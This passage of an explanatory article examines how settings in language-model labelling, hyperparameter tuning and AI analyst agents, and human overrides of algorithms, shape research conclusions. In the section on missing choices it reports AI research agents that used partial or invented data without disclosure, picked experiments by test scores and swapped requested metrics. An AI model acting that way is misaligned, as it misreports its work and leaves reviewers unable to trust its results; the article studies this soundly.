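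With 1,000 human labels, the best method on average was to analyse those labels alone, which reduced the overall risk to about 20 percent. This weakens the case for using models to save money, although the result may not hold for newer models. When people can label only very few texts, adding labels from a strong model still helps. Using the human labels to choose the best-performing model also cut the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

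### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers now use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person in the prompt, ask the model to answer as that person would, and repeat this for hundreds of people to build what they call a silicon sample.

Cummins tested how much the result depends on the configuration by revisiting a widely cited 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues. Argyle's team had hidden one answer at a time from real responses to an American election survey and asked a model to fill it in from the person's other answers. They then measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions, such as church attendance and party, were related in the real and simulated data. The two sets of measurements had a correlation of 0.72, which suggests that the model had captured much of the pattern in the real answers.

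Cummins repeated the procedure on 500 of the respondents with 66 configurations, which combined four models, several temperatures or effort levels, three styles of prompt and two amounts of background information. The correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. He considers most of these configurations defensible, so two careful researchers could reach opposite conclusions about whether the method works.

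That range covers only 53 of the 66 configurations, because in the others the model refused to guess people's gender, age or race. Some of the 53 also had very few complete cases, in one instance six people. Among configurations with at least 100 complete cases, the correlation still ranged from 0.23 to 0.78. Without the three sensitive questions, all 66 configurations were usable, and their correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.86.

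The best configuration unexpectedly used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four models, at a temperature of 1.5. In a separate test with two psychological scales, the same model at that temperature, with full background information, did worse than about three-quarters of the alternatives. So researchers can't safely reuse a configuration just because it worked in someone else's study.

That other test, which had 252 configurations and data from 85 people, also shows how erratic the effect of temperature can be. Among the real people, belief that the world is just had a correlation of 0.26 with a preference between racial groups. GPT-3.5 with detailed background information, answering one question at a time, gave these values:

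| Temperature | Simulated correlation (real value 0.26) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

A researcher who tried only temperatures of 0.5 and 1 would conclude that a higher temperature helps, while one who tried only 1 and 1.5 would conclude the reverse. Some of this variation is chance, since a correlation based on 85 people typically varies by about 0.1 from sample to sample. When Cummins split the real people into random halves, the halves differed from each other about as much as a typical simulation differed from one half. But chance does not explain the whole spread. Even among configurations at temperature 0, which keeps randomness low, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

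Cummins also chose the configuration that best matched half of the real people and tested it on the other half. This worked in the election survey, where the correlation fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. It failed badly with the 85 people. The chosen configuration matched the first half almost perfectly, but in the second half it gave a correlation of −0.02 when the true value was 0.36. With a small human sample, a configuration can easily match by chance, and a researcher who has to collect a large sample may no longer need the simulation.

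### Choosing a model for political texts

McLaren and colleagues found no best configuration for a more ordinary task, labelling political texts. They had six downloadable models label debates among European finance ministers, European Parliament speeches on climate change, American economic news and speeches from New Zealand's parliament, and a different model did best on each. Llama 3.1, one of the two weakest models overall, was best at judging how far a minister approved of a proposal.

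Model size was a poor guide to performance. GPT OSS, the smallest of the six, tied for the best average, and in the DeepSeek R1 family, the version with 8 billion learned weights beat the one with 70 billion. Two commonly recommended prompting techniques, telling the model that it is an expert political scientist and asking it to reason step by step, sometimes improved the labels and sometimes made them worse.

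McLaren and colleagues conclude that interactions between choices matter more than any single choice. A researcher therefore can't choose the best model first and the best prompt afterwards, because a different prompt might have favoured a different model. In their comparison, each model ran at its own default temperature, so some of the differences between models may be due to temperature. The comparison is still the relevant one for someone who would have kept the defaults.

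Researchers who study the politics of language models often give a model a political questionnaire and plot its answers on a map of left and right. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that the language of the questions, the phrasing of the instructions and the format of the answers each shifted the position of most models. If a newspaper tests a chatbot once, in English, the political position it reports may be a result of the settings it chose.

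### When models disagree

Two configurations can disagree without either being faulty. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with people and models. Models agreed more with people on tasks where people agreed more with one another. If trained readers can't agree whether a sentence is populist, a model that differs from one of them has not necessarily made a mistake. The paper proposes using disagreement between models as an easily obtained signal that a text or definition is ambiguous, and reporting a range of results rather than a single figure.

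The LLM hacking study found no clear relation between human agreement and the risk of a wrong conclusion. The two results are compatible because one is about agreement on labels and the other is about the final statistical test, where a few errors concentrated in one group can change the outcome even if people and models agree on almost every text. The study also excluded texts on which the human labellers disagreed, so ambiguity of that kind can't explain much of the 31 percent. Disagreement between models can therefore help our researcher find the articles where her definition of a protest is unclear, but agreement between them would not prove that her conclusion is right.

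## When software chooses the settings

A researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one that produces the most accurate labels is tuning her configuration by hand. Software can do the same for almost any parameter, trying hundreds of settings overnight. AI agents also choose how to analyse the data, and they don't always list their choices.

### How a tuner works

Before an automatic tuner starts, a person has to give it an objective (the score to maximize), a search space (the parameters and the values each may take), validation data for measuring the score, and a limit on the number of trials. The tuner picks a setting from the search space, trains a model with it, scores the model on the validation data, and repeats until it reaches the limit. It keeps the setting with the best score.

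Tuners differ mainly in how they pick the next setting. A grid search tries every combination. Bagnall and Cawley (2018), in *On the Use of Default Parameter Settings in the Empirical Evaluation*, searched 25 values of each of two hyperparameters, or 625 combinations. They scored each combination by ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the training data into ten parts, trains on nine, scores on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been used for scoring. A single search therefore required training 6,250 models.

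A random search draws combinations at random. It often works better than the grid when only a few hyperparameters matter, because 625 random draws try about 625 different values of each one, while the grid tries only 25. If 5 percent of the search space is good enough, 60 random draws will include at least one combination from that part about 95 percent of the time.

A model-guided search, or Bayesian optimization, uses the scores so far to predict which untried settings are likely to score well, and tries those next. The choice of search method may matter less than expected. *The Impact of Automated Parameter Optimization on Defect Prediction Models* (Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues, 2018) compared grid search, random search and two evolutionary methods on models that predict which parts of a program contain bugs. All four gave similar improvements.

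### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a tuner tries 20 settings, each producing a model that is right 80 percent of the time. With 100 validation cases, chance typically moves each score up or down by about 4 percentage points. The tuner reports the highest of the 20 scores, which will average about 87 percent.

| Settings tried (all truly 80%) | Average best score, 100 validation cases | Average best score, 1,000 validation cases |
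|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 86% | 82% |
| 20 | 87% | 82% |
| 100 | 89% | 83% |

The scores in this invented example are independent. A real tuner usually scores every setting on the same cases, so the scores tend to rise and fall together and the exaggeration is smaller.

Noise can also make the tuner pick the wrong setting. If the default is right 82 percent of the time and the 19 alternatives are each right 80 percent of the time, the default will score highest in only about one search in ten (again with 100 cases and independent scores). Researchers call this overtuning. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed many tuning experiments and found that in about 10 percent of cases, the winning configuration did worse on new data than the default or the first one tried. The loss in performance was usually mild but occasionally severe.

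Nested validation corrects the exaggerated score. Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren (2020), in *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms*, divided each dataset into ten parts and set one aside. A tuner compared 100 random settings using only the other nine parts, which it split again into training and validation data. They then scored the best setting on the part they had set aside. They repeated this for each of the ten parts and averaged the results. In the invented example, the average would be about 80 percent, because the cases used for the final score had no influence on the choice of setting.

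Nested validation takes a lot of computation. Weerts and colleagues split the inner data five ways, so one run meant training at least 5,000 models. It also measures the tuning procedure as a whole, since each of the ten searches may pick a different setting. It doesn't stop a tuner from picking an inferior setting, but the researcher will know how well it really performs. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) describes overtuning as an open problem, although some researchers have suggested using a different split of the data for each trial.

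### Tuned settings against defaults

In the older studies, tuning usually beat the defaults, but how much depended on the algorithm and on how bad its default was. Bagnall and Cawley tested support vector machines, which classify cases by drawing a straight or curved boundary between them, on 121 datasets. With the defaults in WEKA, a widely used free package, the straight version was more accurate on 101 datasets and the curved version on 12. After tuning, the curved version was more accurate on 77, so a researcher who kept the defaults would have recommended the worse method. Tuning raised the curved version's accuracy by an average of 16.5 percentage points, against 1.8 for the straight version.

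Much of that gain came from changing a poor default. Random forest combines many decision trees, and an earlier comparison of 179 methods ranked one version of it 5th and WEKA's version 25th. Bagnall and Cawley traced the gap to a small difference in how many predictors each version considers for each tree. A related method, rotation forest, came 15th with its default of 10 trees. Once they tuned the number of trees, it beat both random forest and the support vector machine on average. They suspect researchers had overlooked rotation forest because someone set the default low to save computing time.

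Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tuned 26 methods of predicting faulty code on 18 datasets. Tuning raised ranking accuracy by as much as 40 points on a 100-point scale, where 50 is no better than chance. The gain was more than negligible for 16 methods. For random forest and support vector machines, it was negligible to small. The result for support vector machines seems to conflict with Bagnall and Cawley's, probably because the two studies started from different defaults. Tuning also changed the apparent causes of bugs. In the most extreme case, only 28 percent of the variables that ranked highest after tuning had ranked highest before. Computing for even the three slowest methods would have cost less than a dollar.

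Weerts and colleagues studied which hyperparameters are worth tuning. On 59 datasets, they fixed one hyperparameter at a default, tuned the rest, and compared the result with tuning everything. They calculated most of the defaults from settings that had worked well on the other datasets. For four of the five random forest hyperparameters, fixing the value raised the error rate by no more than about 1 percent in relative terms. Sometimes it lowered the error rate, because 100 random trials were too few to search the larger space properly.

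The main exception was gamma, which controls how tightly a support vector machine's curved boundary follows individual cases. Fixing it at one number raised the error rate by 46 percent on average. With scikit-learn's default at the time, which divided 1 by the number of predictors, the increase was 5 percent. For some hyperparameters, the default should therefore probably be a rule that adapts to the data.

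A more recent comparison found smaller gains for most models. In *The Hidden Cost of Defaults in Recommender System Evaluation*, Berling, Svahn and Said (2025) tuned six models that recommend films. Trying every combination of settings improved NeuMF by 21 percent and the other five by 0.3 to 5 percent. The models ranked in the same order as they had with their defaults, so tuning was not needed to identify the best one.

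### A stopping rule the user did not set

Berling and colleagues were more interested in RecBole, the framework they used for these experiments. RecBole uses another library, HyperOpt, to search for settings, but replaces HyperOpt's stopping rule with its own, which ends random and model-guided searches after 10 trials without improvement. This rule isn't described in the main documentation or the configuration files.

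For a model with 100 possible combinations, searches typically stopped after 10 to 12 trials. A user could easily believe the program had tried all 100, and would then report that it had. As in the air pollution study, the parameter that caused the problem was a stopping rule.

The shortened searches often did no harm. For the model with 100 combinations, they came within 0.0001 of the best score from the full search, which took more than 16 hours. But for the RecVAE model, three of the four shortened searches ended with a lower score than the default, presumably because they stopped before trying anything as good. Berling and colleagues ran each kind of search only twice per model, so they can't say how often this would happen.

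### Many agents, one dataset

A tuner can search only the space that somebody specified. An AI agent that writes and runs its own analysis also chooses what to measure, which cases to exclude and which statistical model to fit, and another agent may make different choices.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had agents built on four language models analyze three datasets, on red cards in football, a trial of AI coding tools, and American election surveys. For each dataset, they gave every agent the same hypothesis and told it exactly which quantity to estimate. Another AI agent audited the 4,946 runs for invented results and invalid methods, and 67 percent passed. The runs that passed still reached different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis and, for the election surveys, about the direction of the effect.

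People disagree in this way too. When 29 human teams analysed the football data in 2018, 20 found significant evidence that referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players and 9 did not. The ease of steering the result is new. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and openly encouraged others to hunt for supporting results. The encouraged agents supported the hypothesis more often, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The audit rejected 57 percent of the runs with encouragement and 21 to 23 percent of those without it. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap in support but did not close it.

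*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) found that a single choice could explain most of a disagreement. The study had 150 agents test six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for one American investment fund. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1 percent a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6 percent. Both measures are defensible, and the choice between them accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the volume estimates.

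The choice of measure also depended on the language model. To test whether the market had become more efficient, all 50 agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 used one family of statistics, and 87 percent of the 100 running its Sonnet 4.6 used another. Like agreement among laboratories that share a default, the agreement among the Opus agents is weak evidence that they chose the right measure. All 150 agents fitted the same kind of trend line. None used the method that 58 percent of human teams had chosen in an earlier study, though Gao and Xiao think the agents' instructions may have encouraged this.

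Asking the agents to review one another did not resolve their disagreements. After reading AI reviews, 42 percent of the agents changed a measure, but the overall spread hardly changed. They then read the five top-rated reports, and many adopted the measures in them. On trading volume, 87 percent of the agents using dollars switched to shares, and 68 percent of those using shares switched to dollars. If a good argument had persuaded them, most of the switches should have been in the same direction.

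Other choices are so small that an analyst might not think to report them. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models at four temperatures and found that the analyses differed even between runs with identical settings. One cause was how the programs sorted tied records, which affected which record counted as a person's or item's first. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 analytical choices Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work fell outside their prepared categories, and that at least one of these choices changed a conclusion. A person who lists the settings an agent must report will probably miss some that matter.

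### Choices missing from the paper

Agents can also make an obviously important choice and leave it out of the report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. The researchers invented a classification puzzle that the systems could not have seen in training, and secretly made 20 or 30 percent of the answers wrong. With 30 percent wrong, a legitimate method should score about 70 percent at best, so anything higher is suspicious.

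In one of 20 runs, Agent Laboratory reported 71 percent, but its code used only part of the data. In another run, it generated artificial data instead of using the data the researchers supplied, and recorded faster training or prototyping as the reason in its logs. Neither paper disclosed this. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or artificial data in five runs, and its papers sometimes omitted this too.

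The systems also chose their datasets badly. When Luo and colleagues asked for four datasets from a randomly ordered list of 20, Agent Laboratory took the first four in 82 percent of the runs where it made a selection. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest of five difficulty levels 18 percent of the time when it had no information about past performance, and 47 percent of the time when it was given the best previous score on each dataset.

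Both systems also used test scores to select which experiments to report, favouring those that did well on the test even if they had done badly in training and validation. This inflates the result, just as reporting the best of 20 noisy scores would. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems deliberately reported only flattering metrics, though the systems sometimes replaced the metric the user had requested.

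A reader of the finished paper is unlikely to spot these mistakes. An AI auditor given only the papers classified them correctly 51 percent of the time, about the same as chance. When it also had the logs and code, it reached 74 percent. Both systems are early and ran on models that newer ones have surpassed. Current agents may make these mistakes less often, but readers would still need the logs to confirm that.

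### Who reads the code

A colleague who reviews an agent's code could catch an artificial dataset or an odd threshold, given time to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that have been put into effect) per engineer within a year.

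| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

AI probably caused only part of the doubling. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate was that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause. The company's pull requests tripled but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. Reviewers mostly coped by approving more changes without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month.

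The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is reassuring about obvious faults but less so about badly chosen settings, which He and colleagues did not examine. They also caution that reversals miss many defects, and they studied only one company, which had unusually generous access to AI tools.

Evidence from elsewhere is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may have caused it. Automated review doesn't seem to solve the volume problem. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI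 to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up, although developers said it helped with quality and speed.

### What a tuner cannot choose

The best argument for automation is that people often choose settings worse than software does. Like a tuner, someone who adjusts settings by hand tries several and keeps the best, but she usually doesn't record how many she tried. A tuner can log every trial, and anyone can run it again. The LLM hacking study showed how much freedom an unrecorded search gives a researcher.

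People also tune some methods more carefully than others. Bagnall and Cawley illustrate this with a story about the Muppet scientist Dr Bunsen Honeydew, who compares his new algorithm with three established ones. He leaves the established ones on their default settings, and his algorithm ranks first. His assistant Beaker then tunes them properly, and the new algorithm ranks last. The results in the story are real, and the "new" algorithm was an ordinary neural network.

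These studies give a strong reason to tune every method by the same procedure. They compared tuners with default settings, so they don't establish that a tuner beats a careful expert. A tuner still depends on the objective, search space and validation data that someone gave it.

The objective a tuner is given can matter more than how it searches. In the invented fraud example, a threshold of 60 produced 90 errors and a threshold of 80 produced 40. A tuner that maximizes accuracy would choose 80. It would even rank flagging nobody, which produces 50 errors, above a threshold of 60. If its objective counted a missed fraud as ten times as bad as a false alarm, it would choose 60. Weerts and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. They calculated a default for C, which sets how heavily a support vector machine penalizes training errors. The default was about 9 when they judged models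 by accuracy and about 16,600 when they judged them by how well the models ranked cases.

The search space limits what the tuner can find. Bagnall and Cawley acknowledge that their ranges were fairly arbitrary, and that they allowed 625 combinations for the support vector machine but only 16 for each kind of forest. If the best value lies outside the range, the tuner returns the best one inside it, with a respectable score.

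The validation data determine whose cases influence the setting. The four health systems in the sepsis study needed different thresholds to catch the same share of cases. If a tuner had records only from the health system that needed the lowest threshold, it would choose that threshold, and nurses at the other three would get many more false alerts.

The software company had also chosen an objective, the number of merged pull requests. This measure showed that output had doubled, but not that nearly a third of pull requests now went without human review.

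## Whether human intervention improves results

Human review takes skilled people's time, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the results. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually performed better. People do better when they have information that the algorithm lacks.

Most of this evidence is about people overriding single outputs. Changing a setting affects every later case, so it can do as much good or harm as thousands of overrides. One old result about settings shows that some of them matter little.

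### Formulas with random weights

A linear model multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds up the results. Usually a regression learns the weights from past cases. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) examined what happens when someone sets the weights without looking at the outcomes, which makes them parameters. He and Bernard Corrigan had taken five prediction tasks, put the predictors on a common scale and given each weight the right sign, so that, for example, a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. They then drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times per task, and also tried equal weights.

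The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless:

| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
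| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights beat the average judge in four tasks and tied in the fifth, while equal weights won in all five. Some of these comparisons are weak, because the people predicting grades were graduate students and the admissions committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 applicants. But the psychiatric predictions came from 29 clinical psychologists. Five of them beat equal weights, and none beat the regression. Dawes knew of no study in which clinical judgement had beaten a formula that used the same information.

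His explanation is that people are good at choosing what to look at and bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw, and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did.

Random weights do well because the exact weights hardly matter. Suppose one model adds $X+2Y$ and another adds $2X+Y$, where $X$ and $Y$ are on the same scale and have a correlation of $r$. The correlation between the two models' predictions is

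$$\frac{4+5r}{5+4r}$$

The models $2X+Y$ and $X+2Y$ weight the predictors differently, but the correlation between their outputs is still 0.80 when the predictors are unrelated and 0.93 when $r$ is 0.5. A wrong sign is far more damaging, because the correlation between $X+Y$ and $X-Y$ is zero.

Equal weights can even predict better than a regression, because a regression with too few cases fits chance patterns in them. Dawes thought a regression needed 15 or 20 cases per predictor to do better than equal weights. In the psychiatric study, which had 78 cases per predictor, the regression predicted much better. In the study of Illinois grades, which had nine, equal weights did better.

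Checking a predictor's sign is therefore worthwhile, but an overseer who argues about whether its weight should be 0.3 or 0.4 is probably wasting her time. This doesn't carry over to thresholds, because a correlation measures how well a model ranks cases, and moving a threshold leaves the ranking unchanged. Remus and Jenicke objected that Dawes had ignored the consequences of different errors. He replied that most such decisions are comparative, since a graduate school with a fixed number of places wants the best applicants. That is a fair answer for graduate schools, but a hospital has no fixed number of sepsis alerts to give out, so it has to choose a threshold.

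### When a reviewer can see the algorithm's answer

Unlike Dawes's judges, who made their predictions without seeing the formula's, people who oversee an algorithm see its answer. They still often do worse than the better of the two would alone, although in principle they could avoid this by accepting the algorithm's answer whenever it was better than their own. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, an average result from the combination would be at about the 41st percentile of results from the better one alone.

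Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. The combination also worsened results on decision tasks, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing. Accepting or rejecting an alert is a decision, so the finding on decision tasks is the relevant one for most of the systems discussed so far.

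An invented example shows how the same reviewer can improve one system and harm another. She checks yes-or-no outputs, catches 60 percent of the wrong ones, and mistakenly rejects 10 percent of the right ones. If the system is right in 70 of 100 cases, she corrects 18 errors and introduces 7, and the total rises to 81. If it is right in 90 cases, she corrects 6 errors and introduces 9, and the total falls to 87. In general, if the system is right a fraction $a$ of the time, and she rejects a fraction $c$ of its wrong outputs and $w$ of its right ones, her overrides help only when

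$$a<\frac{c}{c+w}$$

This reviewer improves results only while the software is less than about 86 percent accurate. If the vendor improves the software beyond that point, she will introduce more errors than she corrects, even if she works just as carefully. But this comparison counts all errors equally. She may still be worth having if she mostly catches dangerous errors and introduces trivial ones.

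Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. They used 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it. But only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. The confidence interval for this loss, 0.18 to 0.52, overlaps the earlier one, so this is not good evidence that the losses have grown.

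Both estimates probably overstate the loss a little. Picking the better of two measured scores tends to favor the luckier one, as it does when a tuner picks the best-scoring parameters. If people and AI were equally good and each average came from 50 measurements, a combination that was just as good would appear to trail the better of the two by about 0.08 standard deviations. This bias could explain part of the loss but not most of it.

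The newer synthesis also has a weakness, because it relied on AI agents to search for the papers, decide which to include and extract the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. A second AI agent, built on a different family of models, mostly agreed with the first, but different models can make the same mistakes.

Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation across studies, but it fits Dawes's view of what each does well. He describes a dispute in the 1970s over which bullet the Denver police should use, in which each side had argued for its favourite. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those goals. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the goals, so the researchers weighted them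 equally. The bullet with the highest score was better at stopping an attacker than the standard one and less likely to cause injury, and the city adopted it. People had chosen the goals and supplied the ratings, and nobody adjusted the result afterwards.

### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

In Dawes's comparisons, the judge and the formula had the same information. But staff at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had better information than the algorithm, because a fault had corrupted some of its inputs.

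People call the hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, and staff decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and staff can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval. For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed incorrect scores, though most were only slightly off.

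De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced. Staff clearly used the tool. They investigated 58 percent of the highest-risk reports before and 71 percent after, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45 percent.

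Staff did not follow the tool blindly. They investigated 66 percent of the reports it labelled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at correcting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. Social workers who visited the families then opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports that should have scored higher, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated reports, which suggests that staff had picked out the families who needed help.

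Staff may never have realized that a score was wrong, but they could still listen to the call and look up the correct figures in the family's records. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. Someone who combines a score with her own reading of the file will partly correct errors she hasn't noticed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who start after the tool's introduction will do as well. They also suggest that showing staff the tool's inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have led them to trust the summary and stop checking the records.

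The overrides also left the fault in place, so the next report went through the same broken query. The study cannot show how well the staff would have done without the tool over the same period, or how a fully automatic system with correct inputs would have compared.

Overrides can also introduce unfairness. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for White ones, which widened the racial gap in detention. In Allegheny County, however, they found that staff followed the tool's mandatory category at similar rates for Black and White children, and in poor and better-off neighbourhoods.

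### Large and small adjustments to sales forecasts

Companies that make or distribute goods often use a computer to forecast demand for each product, and planners then adjust the forecasts. A planner might know, for instance, that a supermarket is about to run a promotion, which can't be predicted from past sales. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. On average, the adjustments made the forecasts more accurate in three of the four.

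Larger adjustments to a forecast tended to improve accuracy the most, and small ones often reduced it. Planners who raised a forecast were much less likely to improve it than planners who lowered one, and they more often moved it in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards optimism.

The larger changes were safer, probably because planners made them mainly when they had a specific reason to think the forecast was far off. An adjustment improves a forecast if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the error. If the computer predicts sales of 1,000 and actual sales are 1,200, raising the forecast by less than 400 helps. If actual sales are 1,020, raising it by more than 40 makes it worse. A large adjustment therefore helps only when the forecast is far off. Many of the small adjustments may have been reactions to noise or attempts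 to look useful.

This is the same distinction as between Dawes's judges and the hotline staff. Intervention usually makes results worse when people reweigh information the algorithm already has, but often improves them when people bring new information. An organisation could therefore require a reason before any override, since a reason like "the shop is running a promotion" is easy to check later, unlike "it looked a bit low". If the same reason keeps turning up, someone should change the model or its settings so planners don't have to make the same correction every month.

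### Why people like a control

People want to be able to intervene, whether or not it helps. Dawes once saw a hospital drop a formula for psychiatric diagnosis because it made obvious errors, even though no known clinician did better. Psychologists now call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey paid people to make accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own judgement and an imperfect algorithm. People were much more willing to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. Those with very limited freedom to modify the forecasts were about as willing to use the algorithm as those with more.

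This is a good argument for offering a control. If a doctor would otherwise ignore a useful model, letting her adjust its output a little could improve her decisions even if most of her adjustments are mistakes. But the benefit comes from getting her to use the model, so it is no reason to think the adjustments themselves are good. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarize research in this area as showing that people will knowingly give up accuracy for some control.

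Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues studied settings for social media feeds in *The Illusion of Control* (2018). People were more satisfied with a feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not match their expectations, they often blamed themselves, even if the controls had been changing it at random.

Users cannot easily tell whether a feed's controls work, because nobody knows exactly what the feed should contain. The same is true of risk scores and labels from a language model. OpenRouter ignored the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7, which made it a placebo control, one that users can adjust without any effect on the output.

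Suppose a hospital demands human oversight of its alert software, and the vendor adds a slider marked from "cautious" to "sensitive". Staff will probably like the software more and complain about it less. Neither reaction shows that the slider affects the alerts, that its range includes the threshold the hospital needs, or that staff know how many more detected cases and false alerts to expect from each step toward "sensitive". The hospital may even be worse off, because staff who believe they are in control have less reason to ask who chose the range.

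Allowing only small adjustments is a particular problem. People seem almost as happy with a small adjustment as with a large one, but in the sales forecasts the small adjustments were the ones that often did harm. A slider that moves a prediction by at most 2 percent would satisfy its users but prevent them from acting on anything important they knew. A nurse who sees that a patient is deteriorating for a reason the model has no data on needs to be able to make a large change or none.

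The hotline instead let staff depart from the score as far as they liked, but required a supervisor's signature to override a mandatory label. The county had therefore set two parameters, the score at which the label appeared and the effort needed to reject it. Organisations can also change how hard it is to disagree through performance targets, which don't appear in the software.

### The 1 percent target

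UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, runs private plans under Medicare Advantage, a publicly funded alternative to traditional Medicare for people over 65 or with disabilities. When a patient leaves hospital for a nursing home, UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long the stay should be. The algorithm looks for similar patients in a database of six million and produces a target discharge date. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the company changed naviHealth's name to Home & Community Care in 2024.

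Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the tool in 2023 for the health news site STAT, in articles reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They report that a case manager, often a licensed therapist, gathers the records, runs the algorithm and recommends either more care or an end to payment. A physician employed by the company then makes the final decision.

Internal documents showed that naviHealth also required case managers to keep their patients' stays close to the length the algorithm projected, within 3 percent in 2022 and within 1 percent in 2023. The company calculated this across all of a manager's patients. Under the 2023 target, if the algorithm allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay for no more than 101. A manager who thought one of them needed five extra days would have to cut four days from the others' stays. The 2023 target did count patients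 who left early to go home or back to hospital, which presumably gave managers a little slack.

The permitted deviation from the prediction was also a setting, although it applied to people instead of software. A 20 percent limit would have let a therapist depart from the prediction when a patient caught pneumonia or fell, whereas a 1 percent limit let her depart from it by only one day in a hundred.

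Nobody can predict recovery that precisely, so even a perfectly fair algorithm would have put many managers over the limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a manager has 30 patients, that the algorithm predicts 17 days for each and is right on average, and that actual stays typically vary by eight days either way. The total should be 510 days, but chance alone would typically move it by about 44 days, and the manager has a margin of five. She would miss the target about 45 percent of the time even if she made no bad decisions, and she could be safe only by shortening stays. For 3,000 patients taken together, chance would push the total over the limit only about one time in eight.

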